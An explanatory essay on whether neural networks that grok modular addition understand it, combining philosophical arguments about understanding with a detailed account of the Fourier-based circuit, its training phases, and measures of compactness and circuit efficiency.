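# Whether neural networks that find compact circuits in their training data understand anything

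## The question and the terms it needs

The question of machine understanding is whether a computer system can understand what it computes or only produce correct output. For most systems, people have to argue from behaviour, because nobody can say exactly what happens inside them. One exception is a neural network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to do modular addition in a small experiment, reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their modulus was 113, which allows 12,769 different sums, and they gave the network the answers to 30 per cent of them.

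The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a program that had only stored the answers would. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. When they examined the network's workings, they found a short general procedure for adding, and training had largely removed the stored answers.

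Some philosophers regard this as a machine coming to understand something, while others see one kind of number-crunching replacing another. The two sides mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what understanding requires, so it helps to define some terms first.

### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total on after a simple adjustment. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 gets a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Training changes the weights, which changes the totals. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a network that takes in the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image and returns a probability that the image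 shows a cat.

During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's answer with the right one and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The examples used for these corrections are the training data, and the examples that researchers hold back for checking are the test data. With a modulus of 113, the training data might contain 55 + 71 = 13 and the test data 55 + 72 = 14.

Memorisation means storing the answers to particular training examples without learning a rule that gives the answers to other examples. A pupil who has learnt a list of sums by heart, for instance, is stuck on any sum that isn't on it. A lookup table is a complete list of inputs and their outputs, with no rule connecting them. Generalisation means giving correct answers to examples that were not in the training data, as a child does when sorting unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats.

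Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which networks that could fit entirely random labels without error still generalised well when trained on real labels. Researchers had previously expected a network with enough capacity to memorise all its training data to generalise badly. A network with a perfect score on its training data may therefore generalise well or badly.

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples perfectly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, in networks trained on small artificial datasets. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the discovery came about because a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The novelist Robert Heinlein coined the word for an alien form of deep understanding. The name therefore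 suggests that the networks understand something, so it is best to treat it only as a label for a delay in a learning curve.

Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which favours solutions with less total weight. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so a single weight of 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred weights of 1. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without a penalty of this general kind.

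A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. One well-known circuit completes repeated pairs of words. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Jordan" after the next "Michael". To test whether a circuit produces a behavior, researchers use ablation, which is switching off part of a network to see what its output depends on. If the network stops completing repeated pairs when they switch off this circuit, and its other behavior doesn't change, the circuit was responsible.

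The addition network is a toy model, a small network trained on one simple task so that researchers can fully analyse how it works. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are much bigger, and their basic training task is to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Findings about the toy model may not apply to them.

### Right answers, facts, know-how and understanding why

Someone who says that 55 + 71 makes 13 on the 113-number circle is right, but may have guessed. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues use an example to show that test scores, too, can leave the question of understanding open. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP consults a finite list of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as half the gravitational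 acceleration times the square of the time, but gets only 76 per cent right because the formula ignores air friction. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in test performance has to rank LOOK-UP higher, but someone who treats performance only as evidence of what is inside a program can rank EQUATION higher, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the list does not.

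In the addition network, the score and the internal structure improved together, so this case doesn't require that choice. But a lookup table with all 12,769 entries would match the network on every sum. If the network understands something that the table does not, the difference must be in how it gets its answers or how it learned to get them that way.

Knowing a fact requires more than being right about it, but it is still quite easy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, a person can know that it is raining just by looking, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Similarly, a person who has read in a reliable table that 55 + 71 makes 13 knows that fact but may know nothing about the neighbouring sums.

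Know-how is the ability to do something reliably, whether or not one can explain how. An athlete can know how to catch a ball without knowing any physics. Freeborn is willing to say that such an athlete understands something about how balls move, because the athlete has in effect absorbed a model of their paths. This choice is substantive, because on a stricter usage the athlete has only a skill and lacks the physicist's understanding. A network that adds flawlessly would, on that evidence alone, resemble the athlete.

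Philosophers use "explanatory understanding" to mean understanding why something is so. Grimm, in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, distinguishes knowing that an eclipse occurred from understanding why it did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone understands why the coffee spilled by connecting the spill with a knee that jostled the table. For the sum, the explanation is that 55 and 71 make 126, and subtracting a full turn of 113 leaves 13. A person who has grasped this can also say that the answer would be 26 if the circle had 100 numbers. Nobody can ask the addition network about a circle of a different size, because its only inputs are the two numbers to be added and an equals sign.

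Philosophers dispute how far apart these achievements are. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, reports that philosophers of science generally took understanding to be a kind of knowledge, while nearly all the leading epistemologists who had considered the matter denied it. He sides with the philosophers of science. The dispute matters for machines because knowledge, on the standard view, involves true belief, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems believe anything. If understanding is knowledge and knowledge needs belief, the addition network would need beliefs about numbers before its circuit could count toward understanding. To avoid this requirement, Chen and colleagues suggest letting internal representations with the right causal or explanatory content stand in for beliefs.

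### The inference in dispute

Beckmann and Queloz describe what happened in the addition network as a passage from rote memorisation to "principled understanding", by which they mean a grasp of the rule that unifies many separate facts. Reduced to its steps, the reasoning is this:

1. The network replaced stored cases with a general procedure.
2. Replacing stored cases with the principle that unifies them is a form of understanding.
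3. So the network understands.

A critic who denies premise 1 holds that the network contains no general procedure, only stored material and statistical association. One model for this view is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by looking up its outputs in an enormous table of inputs and outputs. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop 2020) comes close to this view in claiming that a trained network has no internal representation of how its training examples relate to one another.

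This denial is hard to sustain for the addition network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the handful of periodic signals that the procedure uses, performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95 per cent of them, it improved slightly. A store of separate answers would not behave like that. The denial is more plausible for a large language model, which can hold memorised text and general procedures side by side.

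Most philosophical objections are to premise 2, and they come from people who agree on little else. Freeborn thinks that networks often do understand to some degree, but holds that compressing cases into a shorter rule is necessary for understanding and not sufficient. An image classifier can compress its training data by relying on the backgrounds of the pictures, in which case it has found a short rule about the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues note that a philosopher might also require conscious experience and the right kind of history connecting the system with its subject. Bishop rejects the premise for all computers, arguing that computation "cannot understand anything at all", and relies on John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If Bishop is right, the details of a network's circuits make no difference to whether it understands.

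Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a different reason to deny understanding. They argue that a system trained only on the forms of language, that is, the marks or sounds themselves, cannot learn what the forms mean. Their argument is about language models. Applied to the addition network, the objection would be that the procedure manipulates 113 arbitrary labels and that only the researchers connect those labels with numbers.

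The inference also has a gap, because premise 1 is about a procedure that produces answers, while premise 2 is about a principle that explains them. A car's mileage counter does modular addition every time it rolls over to zero, and nobody thinks it understands why. Defenders of the inference can reply that an engineer built the rule into the counter, whereas the network replaced stored cases with a rule it arrived at from examples. That reply makes a system's history part of what understanding is. Anyone who dislikes that result has to find a relevant difference in how the network and the counter work now, and it's not obvious what that difference would be.

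### Three camps

The wider debate is about large language models. In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann sort the positions in it into three camps. One camp, the anthropomorphisers, applies words like "understanding" to these models without reservation; Queloz and Beckmann cite Cappelen and Dever, and Piantadosi and Hill. Many researchers do the same in passing, without intending an argument. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), a technical paper on a related arithmetic task, describes grokking as a transition from memorisation to "genuine algorithmic understanding" but does not explain what "understanding" adds. Bender and Koller collected similar phrases from the language-model literature and asked authors who mean them as technical terms to define them.

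The deflationists allow only statistical or mathematical description. Queloz and Beckmann count Bishop and the philosopher Luciano Floridi among them, and Bender and Koller belong here too. Bender and Koller take understanding an utterance to mean working out what the speaker intends to communicate by it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages alone. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. In principle, a system with access to more than text could overcome this objection, but Bishop's argument applies to every computer.

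The third group, the indifferentists, think the question is pointless because, if the outputs are good, it does not matter how the model arrived at them. Queloz and Beckmann say that people practise this view more often than they defend it in print, and cite a 2020 paper by Krishnan and a 2025 paper by Carlini and Scarfe. An indifferentist need not deny either premise, only that the conclusion matters.

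They begin their answer to the indifferentists with a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The doctor needs to ask how the model produced the answer, and whether that process follows the real connections between causes and symptoms. A score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark is not enough, since shortcuts can earn such a score and fail on an unusual patient. The doctor also cannot check the model's record on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on what the disease is. They argue against the deflationist that anyone who distinguishes shortcuts from a process that follows the real connections has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

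The argument shows that users need to tell sound procedures from fragile ones, but it is less convincing that they need the word "understanding" to do so. A deflationist could call a procedure sound, trust it accordingly, and still deny that it understands anything. The need to tell them apart hardly arises for the addition network, since anyone who doubts the circuit can check all 12,769 sums, but nobody can check every question a doctor might ask a language model.

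## How a small network learned to add on a circle

Power and colleagues at OpenAI discovered grokking while training a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. They gave it equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stood for an operation such as addition or division on a circle of 97 numbers. The network trained on some of the equations and then had to complete the others. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols were numbers at all. The network could learn their properties only from the equations.

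In the team's most dramatic published run, the training data was half of the division table. The network got almost all of those equations right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of the equations right. Few people would deliberately train a network for that long, so the effect was discovered only through a forgotten training run. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), automatic tests alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy.

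Networks took much longer to generalise when they had less training data. On a task about rearranging five objects, when networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, each percentage point of data the researchers removed increased the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learnt modular addition. The numbers formed a ring, and adding 8 to a number gave the next one around the ring. This suggested that the network had picked up the circular structure of the task, but the team did not work out how the network used it.

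### A network small enough to take apart

Nanda and colleagues simplified the experiment enough to answer that question. They cut the transformer to one layer and set the modulus to 113. The input is the two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is represented as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else, so again the network gets no information about order or size.

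The numbers then pass through four stages. An embedding, a table of weights, turns each symbol into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, carry those values from the two numbers to the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result. An output stage then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

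The researchers trained the network on about 3,830 sums, 30 per cent of the total, and held back the other 8,900 or so. They used fairly strong weight decay and made 40,000 passes through the training data. The network had memorised its training sums by about pass 1,400, some 8,000 passes before its accuracy on the test sums rose sharply.

### The procedure, with 55 + 71 as an example

The network's procedure treats addition as turning. If the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, they sit about 3.19 degrees apart, with 55 at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees. Turning through both angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn doesn't change the direction.

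It does not store the angles themselves, though. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each point on the circle. To get from the coordinates of two points to the coordinates of their sum, it needs the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 55, the cosine is −0.997 and the sine is 0.083. For 71, they are −0.692 and −0.722. The first formula gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750, and the second gives −0.058 + 0.719 = 0.661. Within rounding error, these are the coordinates of 13.

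The network still has to turn these coordinates into an answer, and it does so by comparing them with every candidate. If C is the angle of a candidate c, the comparison is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C.

This equals 1 when the candidate lies in exactly the right direction and falls towards −1 as the candidate moves to the opposite side of the circle. The cosine and sine of C are fixed for each candidate, so the output stage can store them as weights and only has to multiply and add.

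With this circle alone, 13 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. The right answer, 13, scores highest, but an error of 0.2 per cent in the computation could reverse the result. Training also favours a clear lead, because the network turns its scores into probabilities, and the correction is larger when the right answer has a lower probability.

The network gets a clear lead by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step of one covers k times the basic angle. With k = 14, for example, a step covers 44.6 degrees, and counting from 0 to 112 takes 14 trips round the circle. No two numbers land on the same point, because 113 is prime, but numbers that used to be neighbours are now far apart. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It goes through the same steps on each circle and adds up the results,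 so the score of a candidate c is the sum, over these five values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where 2π is a full turn. For 55 + 71, four of the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 (off by 1) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 (off by 8) | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
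| 29 (off by 16) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The right answer, 13, is the only one at which all five waves peak. Frequency 14 alone barely separates 13 from 21, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full cycle of 113. Frequency 35 separates them clearly by placing them almost opposite each other on the circle. The strongest wrong answers, 29 and 110, get little more than half of the winning score. These scores count the five waves equally. The real network gives them somewhat different weights, but the right answer still comes first as long as the weights are positive.

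The method suits a system whose basic operations are multiplying by weights and adding, though people don't add this way. The harder part for such a system is multiplying two of its own signals, as in cos A × cos B. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads do some of this multiplication, each for a single frequency, while the other two mainly make the signals larger. The layer of neurons does the rest of the multiplication.

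They did not explain how the neurons multiply, when each one only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, for a related network that adds by a slightly different route. They showed that each neuron's contribution is like one narrow rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), where 59 is their network's modulus instead of 113. They could then use the weights alone to put a limit on the error, without running the network on every possible sum.

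*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of a simpler network without attention. Each of its neurons produces the right wave plus some unwanted ones. Because the neurons' waves start at different points, most of the unwanted ones cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

### Evidence that the network computes this

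Right answers alone do not show that the network uses this procedure, so Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of it in the weights. They then interfered with the network to see whether its answers depended on those traces.

To find the traces, they used the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, much like splitting a chord into notes. A pattern over 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies, and a table of unrelated answers would probably contain most of them. In the embedding, only six were appreciably strong, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those.

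The later parts had the same structure. The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. The researchers then measured what the neurons send along each of these patterns, and found that a single cosine or sine wave of the *sum* of the two inputs accounted for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence for the angle-addition step in particular, because a network that only kept separate waves for the two inputs would not produce waves of their sum.

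They also compared the formula with the network's final scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores.

A pattern can exist in a network without contributing to the output, so the ablations matter more. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores considerably increased the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The loss is close to 0 when the network gives nearly all of the probability to the right answer, and about 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly over 113 answers. Blocking the ten paths from the neurons to the answers raised the loss on the test sums from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

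Keeping only the five frequencies, by contrast, cut the loss by 70 per cent. The 5 per cent of variation that the formula leaves unexplained therefore seems to be mostly noise. It doesn't help the network's performance, because the loss also fell when the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's.

The match is less exact for individual neurons. Of the 512, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the other 79 fitted less well. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the output of all 433 with the formula's predictions, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. The researchers could therefore describe what the network computes nearly completely, but their account of how each part contributes was somewhat rougher.

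Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned the same procedure but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Such differences can arise in simpler networks, as He and colleagues explain, because each neuron's starting weights contain faint traces of all the frequencies, which compete as they grow. The winner is usually one that starts out relatively strong, with its input and output waves already nearly in step. So the frequencies depend on the random starting weights, but Nanda and colleagues found some version of the procedure in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised, including two-layer networks and networks trained on moduli of 53 and 109. Later researchers have, though, found other procedures in networks of a different design.

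As Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, none of this explains why training leads to such a procedure. Even if a network can add with waves, training won't necessarily find that solution.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could check how far the circuit had developed in copies saved earlier in training. To calculate the restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies, which shows how well the circuit would do alone. To calculate the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, which shows how well it could do using memorised answers.

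| Phase | Passes | Loss on test sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Total squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | rises | starts to fall | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | falls sharply |

In the memorisation phase, the network gets its training sums right without the five frequencies, so removing them does no harm. He et al. found that in this phase their networks could also do the training sums with the two numbers swapped, so a network trained on 55 + 71 could do 71 + 55. The networks failed completely on all other unseen sums.

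Over about 8,000 passes during circuit formation, the network relies more and more on the five frequencies, even for sums it had already memorised. The evidence for this is that the excluded loss rises. Accuracy doesn't reveal the change, because the network still gets all the training sums right and most of the test sums wrong.

In the cleanup phase, the network loses its memorised answers. With the circuit in place, those answers no longer help on the training sums, but they still add to the total weight, so weight decay shrinks them. Accuracy on the test sums rises sharply during this phase, even though most of the circuit formed some time earlier.

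Accuracy on unseen sums stays low while the circuit grows because the memorised weights interfere with it. Those weights were fitted to the training sums, and on any other sum they add more or less arbitrary amounts to the scores. Suppose that, on some unseen sum, the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1, later 2 and later 3, while the memorised weights add 4 to one of the wrong answers. The network gives the wrong answer the whole time, although its circuit has become three times as strong. When the 4 shrinks to less than 3, the network gives the right answer. This happens on thousands of unseen sums at about the same time, so the accuracy curve jumps.

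When Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training, accuracy went up. The network could have generalised earlier if something had cleared away the memorised material.

The circuit grows gradually, but not every change inside the network is gradual. The restricted loss begins to fall well before the jump, though its curve bends when the jump begins, and the weights lose most of their other frequencies quite quickly during cleanup.

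*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, discusses another possible explanation of sudden jumps. Accuracy counts a near miss as wrong, so it can jump even when a network is improving steadily. This probably explains part of the jump here, but it can't explain all of it, because the loss does take near misses into account, and the loss on the test sums also drops suddenly.

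Barez and colleagues also note that measures like these are limited because researchers derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at pass 5,000 without knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

Later experiments have made the role of weight decay less clear. Nanda and colleagues saw the total squared weight fall during both circuit formation and cleanup. This fits their finding that grokking needed some form of regularisation, meaning weight decay or another training method that discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. A paper by He and colleagues also describes three stages, but in their networks the weights are still growing when the test loss drops sharply, and weight decay dominates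 only in the last stage.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, got networks to grok addition with a modulus of 113 without any regularisation. They argue that a rounding problem normally prevents this. Once a network gets all its training sums right, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores, which doesn't change any answers. Eventually the scores are so far apart that the computer rounds the smaller terms away, and the corrections that would improve the network drop to zero. When Prieto and colleagues changed the function that turns scores into probabilities to prevent this, the networks generalised, and their weights grew substantially as they did. Weight decay is therefore not the only way to get from memorised answers to a general solution.

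### The circuit without the delay

The delay is the best-known part of these experiments, but a network can learn the circuit without it. When Nanda and colleagues used 60 per cent or more of the sums as training data, accuracy on the training and test sums rose together, and the trained networks used the same procedure as the others. Networks trained on only 10 or 20 per cent of the sums had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data.

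The delay also depends on how the numbers enter the network. Prieto and colleagues replaced each number's list of 113 entries with a random string of 14 binary digits, which makes the sums harder to memorise, and the delay disappeared. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of network sizes that reliably show a delay shrinks as the modulus increases, and that for the moduli 193, 197 and 199, none of the sampled sizes produced a delay in all ten runs.

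It seems more reasonable to base the claim that the network understands addition on the circuit it ended up with than on its having replaced stored cases with a general procedure. The network trained on 30 per cent of the sums did make that replacement. A network trained on 60 per cent ends up with the same procedure but shows no sign of a period in which it had only stored cases. Anyone who thinks the replacement itself matters has to say that one of these networks may understand addition while the other does not, even though they now work in the same way. The delay before the first network generalised is useful to researchers because it lets them observe memorisation and generalisation separately.

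### How far the result extends to other tasks

Modular addition is a favourable case because it has an exact rule that fits the kind of arithmetic networks do well. Power and colleagues also tried operations that fit less well. One of them, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, can be written as a short rule, but their networks only memorised the training data and never generalised within the available training time, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

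A network can fail in the same way on ordinary arithmetic. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that reached about 98 per cent accuracy on the kinds of addition and subtraction problems it had trained on, but stayed at 0 per cent on a number pair held back from training, however long it trained.

Nanda and colleagues found the delay in three more tasks, including five-digit addition. A network trained repeatedly on the same 700 sums fitted them first and generalised later. A network given new random sums at every step showed no gap between training and test performance, since it almost never saw the same sum twice. These learning curves show that the delay is not peculiar to modular addition, but they can't show whether a network has learned a short general procedure or a collection of heuristics that happens to cover the test data.

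The five-digit result is relevant to large language models because their training is more like the second case. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of them go through their training text only about once, and that the text covers many tasks, which they learn at different rates. Such a model is never at a point where it has fitted all its data but not yet generalised, so researchers have to redefine grokking before they can look for it there. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments carry over to training on this scale. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do.

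The method of analysis may not carry over easily either. Nanda and colleagues analyzed their network largely by hand, and it had one task and one circuit. They expect larger models to have many more circuits, which will also be larger and solve much harder problems. Their ablations were so informative because almost nothing else in the network could produce the right answers without the five frequencies. In a model with several ways of reaching the same answer, removing one might change very little, even if the model normally relies on it.

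## In what sense the learned circuit is compact

A full table of sums on the 113-number circle has 12,769 entries. Picking one answer out of 113 takes about 6.82 bits (log₂ 113), so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained is far bigger. It has 65,536 weights in its attention heads, about 131,700 in its layer of neurons, and about 29,400 in the parts that turn symbols into internal values and internal values into scores. At 32 bits each, these roughly 226,700 weights take more than 7 million bits.

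The network is about 80 times as big as the table, so its circuit can't be compact in the sense of taking up little space. The network also had room to memorise a list of answers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how much random data small transformers can memorise and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, the addition network could store about 178,000 bits, twice what the full table needs and nearly seven times what the answers to its training sums need.

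### Description length

Description length gives a better sense of "compact". It is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to state whatever in the data the rule leaves undetermined. This total is written L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the rule, or hypothesis, D is the data, and L is length in bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

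A lookup table gives every sum correctly, so its second term is zero, but its first term is as long as the data, and the total is still 87,000 bits. The Python expression (a+b)%113 also gives every sum correctly, and it is only nine characters, or 72 bits. Even a rule with a few mistakes does well by this measure. If an equally long rule got ten sums wrong, identifying each mistake would take about 14 bits and correcting it would take 7, so the total would still be under 300 bits.

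The figure of 72 bits doesn't count Python itself, including its instructions for adding and finding remainders. A network has no such instructions and has to build them out of weights, so it needs many more bits to represent the same rule.

The learned circuit is compact, though, in the sense that a short description captures what many of the addition network's weights do. The stage that leads from the neurons to the answers contains 80,000 weights, and their combined effect is a grid of 57,856 numbers, one for each pairing of a neuron with an answer. This grid consists almost entirely of the ten wave patterns already described, so anyone who knows the patterns can reproduce it almost exactly from 5,120 numbers, which give the strength of each pattern for each of the 512 neurons. Because 433 of the neurons mostly serve a single frequency and need only two numbers each instead of ten, about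 1,700 numbers would come close.

### Measuring compactness during training

Researchers have used several measures to follow how compact a network is as it trains.

| Measure | In the addition network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | About 226,700 throughout | Training doesn't change it |
| Total squared weight | Falls during circuit formation and cleanup | Small weights can still hold a lot of detail |
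| Active frequencies | Five out of a possible 56 | Useful only once someone has found the procedure |
| Compressed size of the weights | Rises, then falls, in similar networks | Gives only an upper limit |

The number of frequencies is the most striking of these, since it takes only about 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 the network uses. But counting frequencies doesn't help with a network whose procedure nobody has worked out.

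Total weight is easy to measure in any network, but it doesn't measure how many bits the weights hold. A weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.001, has about 1,000 possible values and so holds about 10 bits. If the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.1 and the steps to 0.0001, the weight is smaller but still holds about 10 bits. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to relying on total weight, and reports that networks trained with weight decay do store information in such fine detail.

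They measured compressed size instead. Ideally they would have used the length of the shortest program that reproduces the weights, known as Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method can compute it. The combined size of the compressed file and its decompression program is an upper limit on that length, because together they form a program that reproduces the weights.

Ordinary compression is almost useless here because much of the information in the weights is random noise from their starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network before compressing it. They rounded the weights and replaced the grids of weights with simpler ones built from fewer patterns, using a program to search for the combination of these changes that gave the smallest file without changing the loss by more than a set amount. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller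 than those from simpler methods.

The researchers measured the complexity of transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with regularisation, complexity rose while the network memorised its examples and fell as it generalised. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The rise and fall appeared whether they allowed a large or a small change in the loss.

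Some of the fall in complexity probably comes from the training method, because DeMoss and colleagues added to weight decay a penalty on the same kind of complexity that their compression method removes. The result also depends on good compression. When they only rounded the weights, they no longer saw the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone.

Even after this method compresses the network's 7 million bits by a factor of 40, about 180,000 bits remain, which is twice the size of the table. DeMoss and colleagues also tried to use their complexity measurements in a theorem that limits a network's errors on new examples, but all of their networks were too complex for the theorem to guarantee anything. Their work supports the claim that a network becomes simpler as it generalises, but it doesn't show that the whole network describes the sums more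 briefly than a list would.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives better evidence for that stronger claim, from networks of different sizes. The answers to half of the division table for 113 numbers take about 43,000 bits. If each weight can store 0.785 bits, a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorise them. Networks slightly smaller than this got nearly all of the training and test examples right. If the estimate of capacity is roughly correct, they had learned something shorter than the list of answers.

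### Why a general circuit costs less weight

Compressed size shows that networks become simpler, but not why. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation based on total weight.

A network that has fitted its training sums can still reduce its loss by raising its scores, and with them its confidence. This normally takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks weights, so training settles where the two effects balance. Suppose a network contains two circuits that both get the training sums right, but one needs less weight to produce the same score. Strengthening that circuit reduces the loss as much as strengthening the other but adds less to the weight-decay penalty, so it ends up stronger. Varma and colleagues call it the more efficient circuit.

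On their account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to develop. The network therefore memorises its examples first, and training then gradually shifts the network towards the more efficient general circuit.

Which circuit needs less weight depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new example, while a general circuit already gets the new example right. Suppose, for illustration, that to reach a given level of confidence, the general circuit needs 20 units of weight however many sums there are, and the memorising circuit needs one unit for every 50 sums. With 500 training sums, the memorising circuit needs 10 units, less than the general circuit. With 3,830, about the number that Nanda and colleagues used, it needs about 77. The two circuits need the same weight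 at 1,000 sums, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

To check this, they studied memorisation and the general circuit in separate networks. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, so these networks could only memorise. For the general circuit, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that over 95 per cent of the size of the scores came from the waves described earlier. As the dataset grew, the memorisers needed more weight to produce the same score, but the general networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorisers were more efficient than some of the general networks.

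The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it then trains on fewer sums than the critical number, because memorising becomes more efficient. They trained networks on all the sums and then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. As the theory had also predicted, the subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They found the same effect in other arithmetic tasks.

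Ungrokking poses a difficulty for the view that the network understands addition. The network could have understood addition and then lost that understanding, as people do when they forget things. But it lost the general procedure through further training on sums it already got right, and the smaller dataset contained nothing new or false. The procedure lasted only as long as it was the more efficient way to fit the training data.

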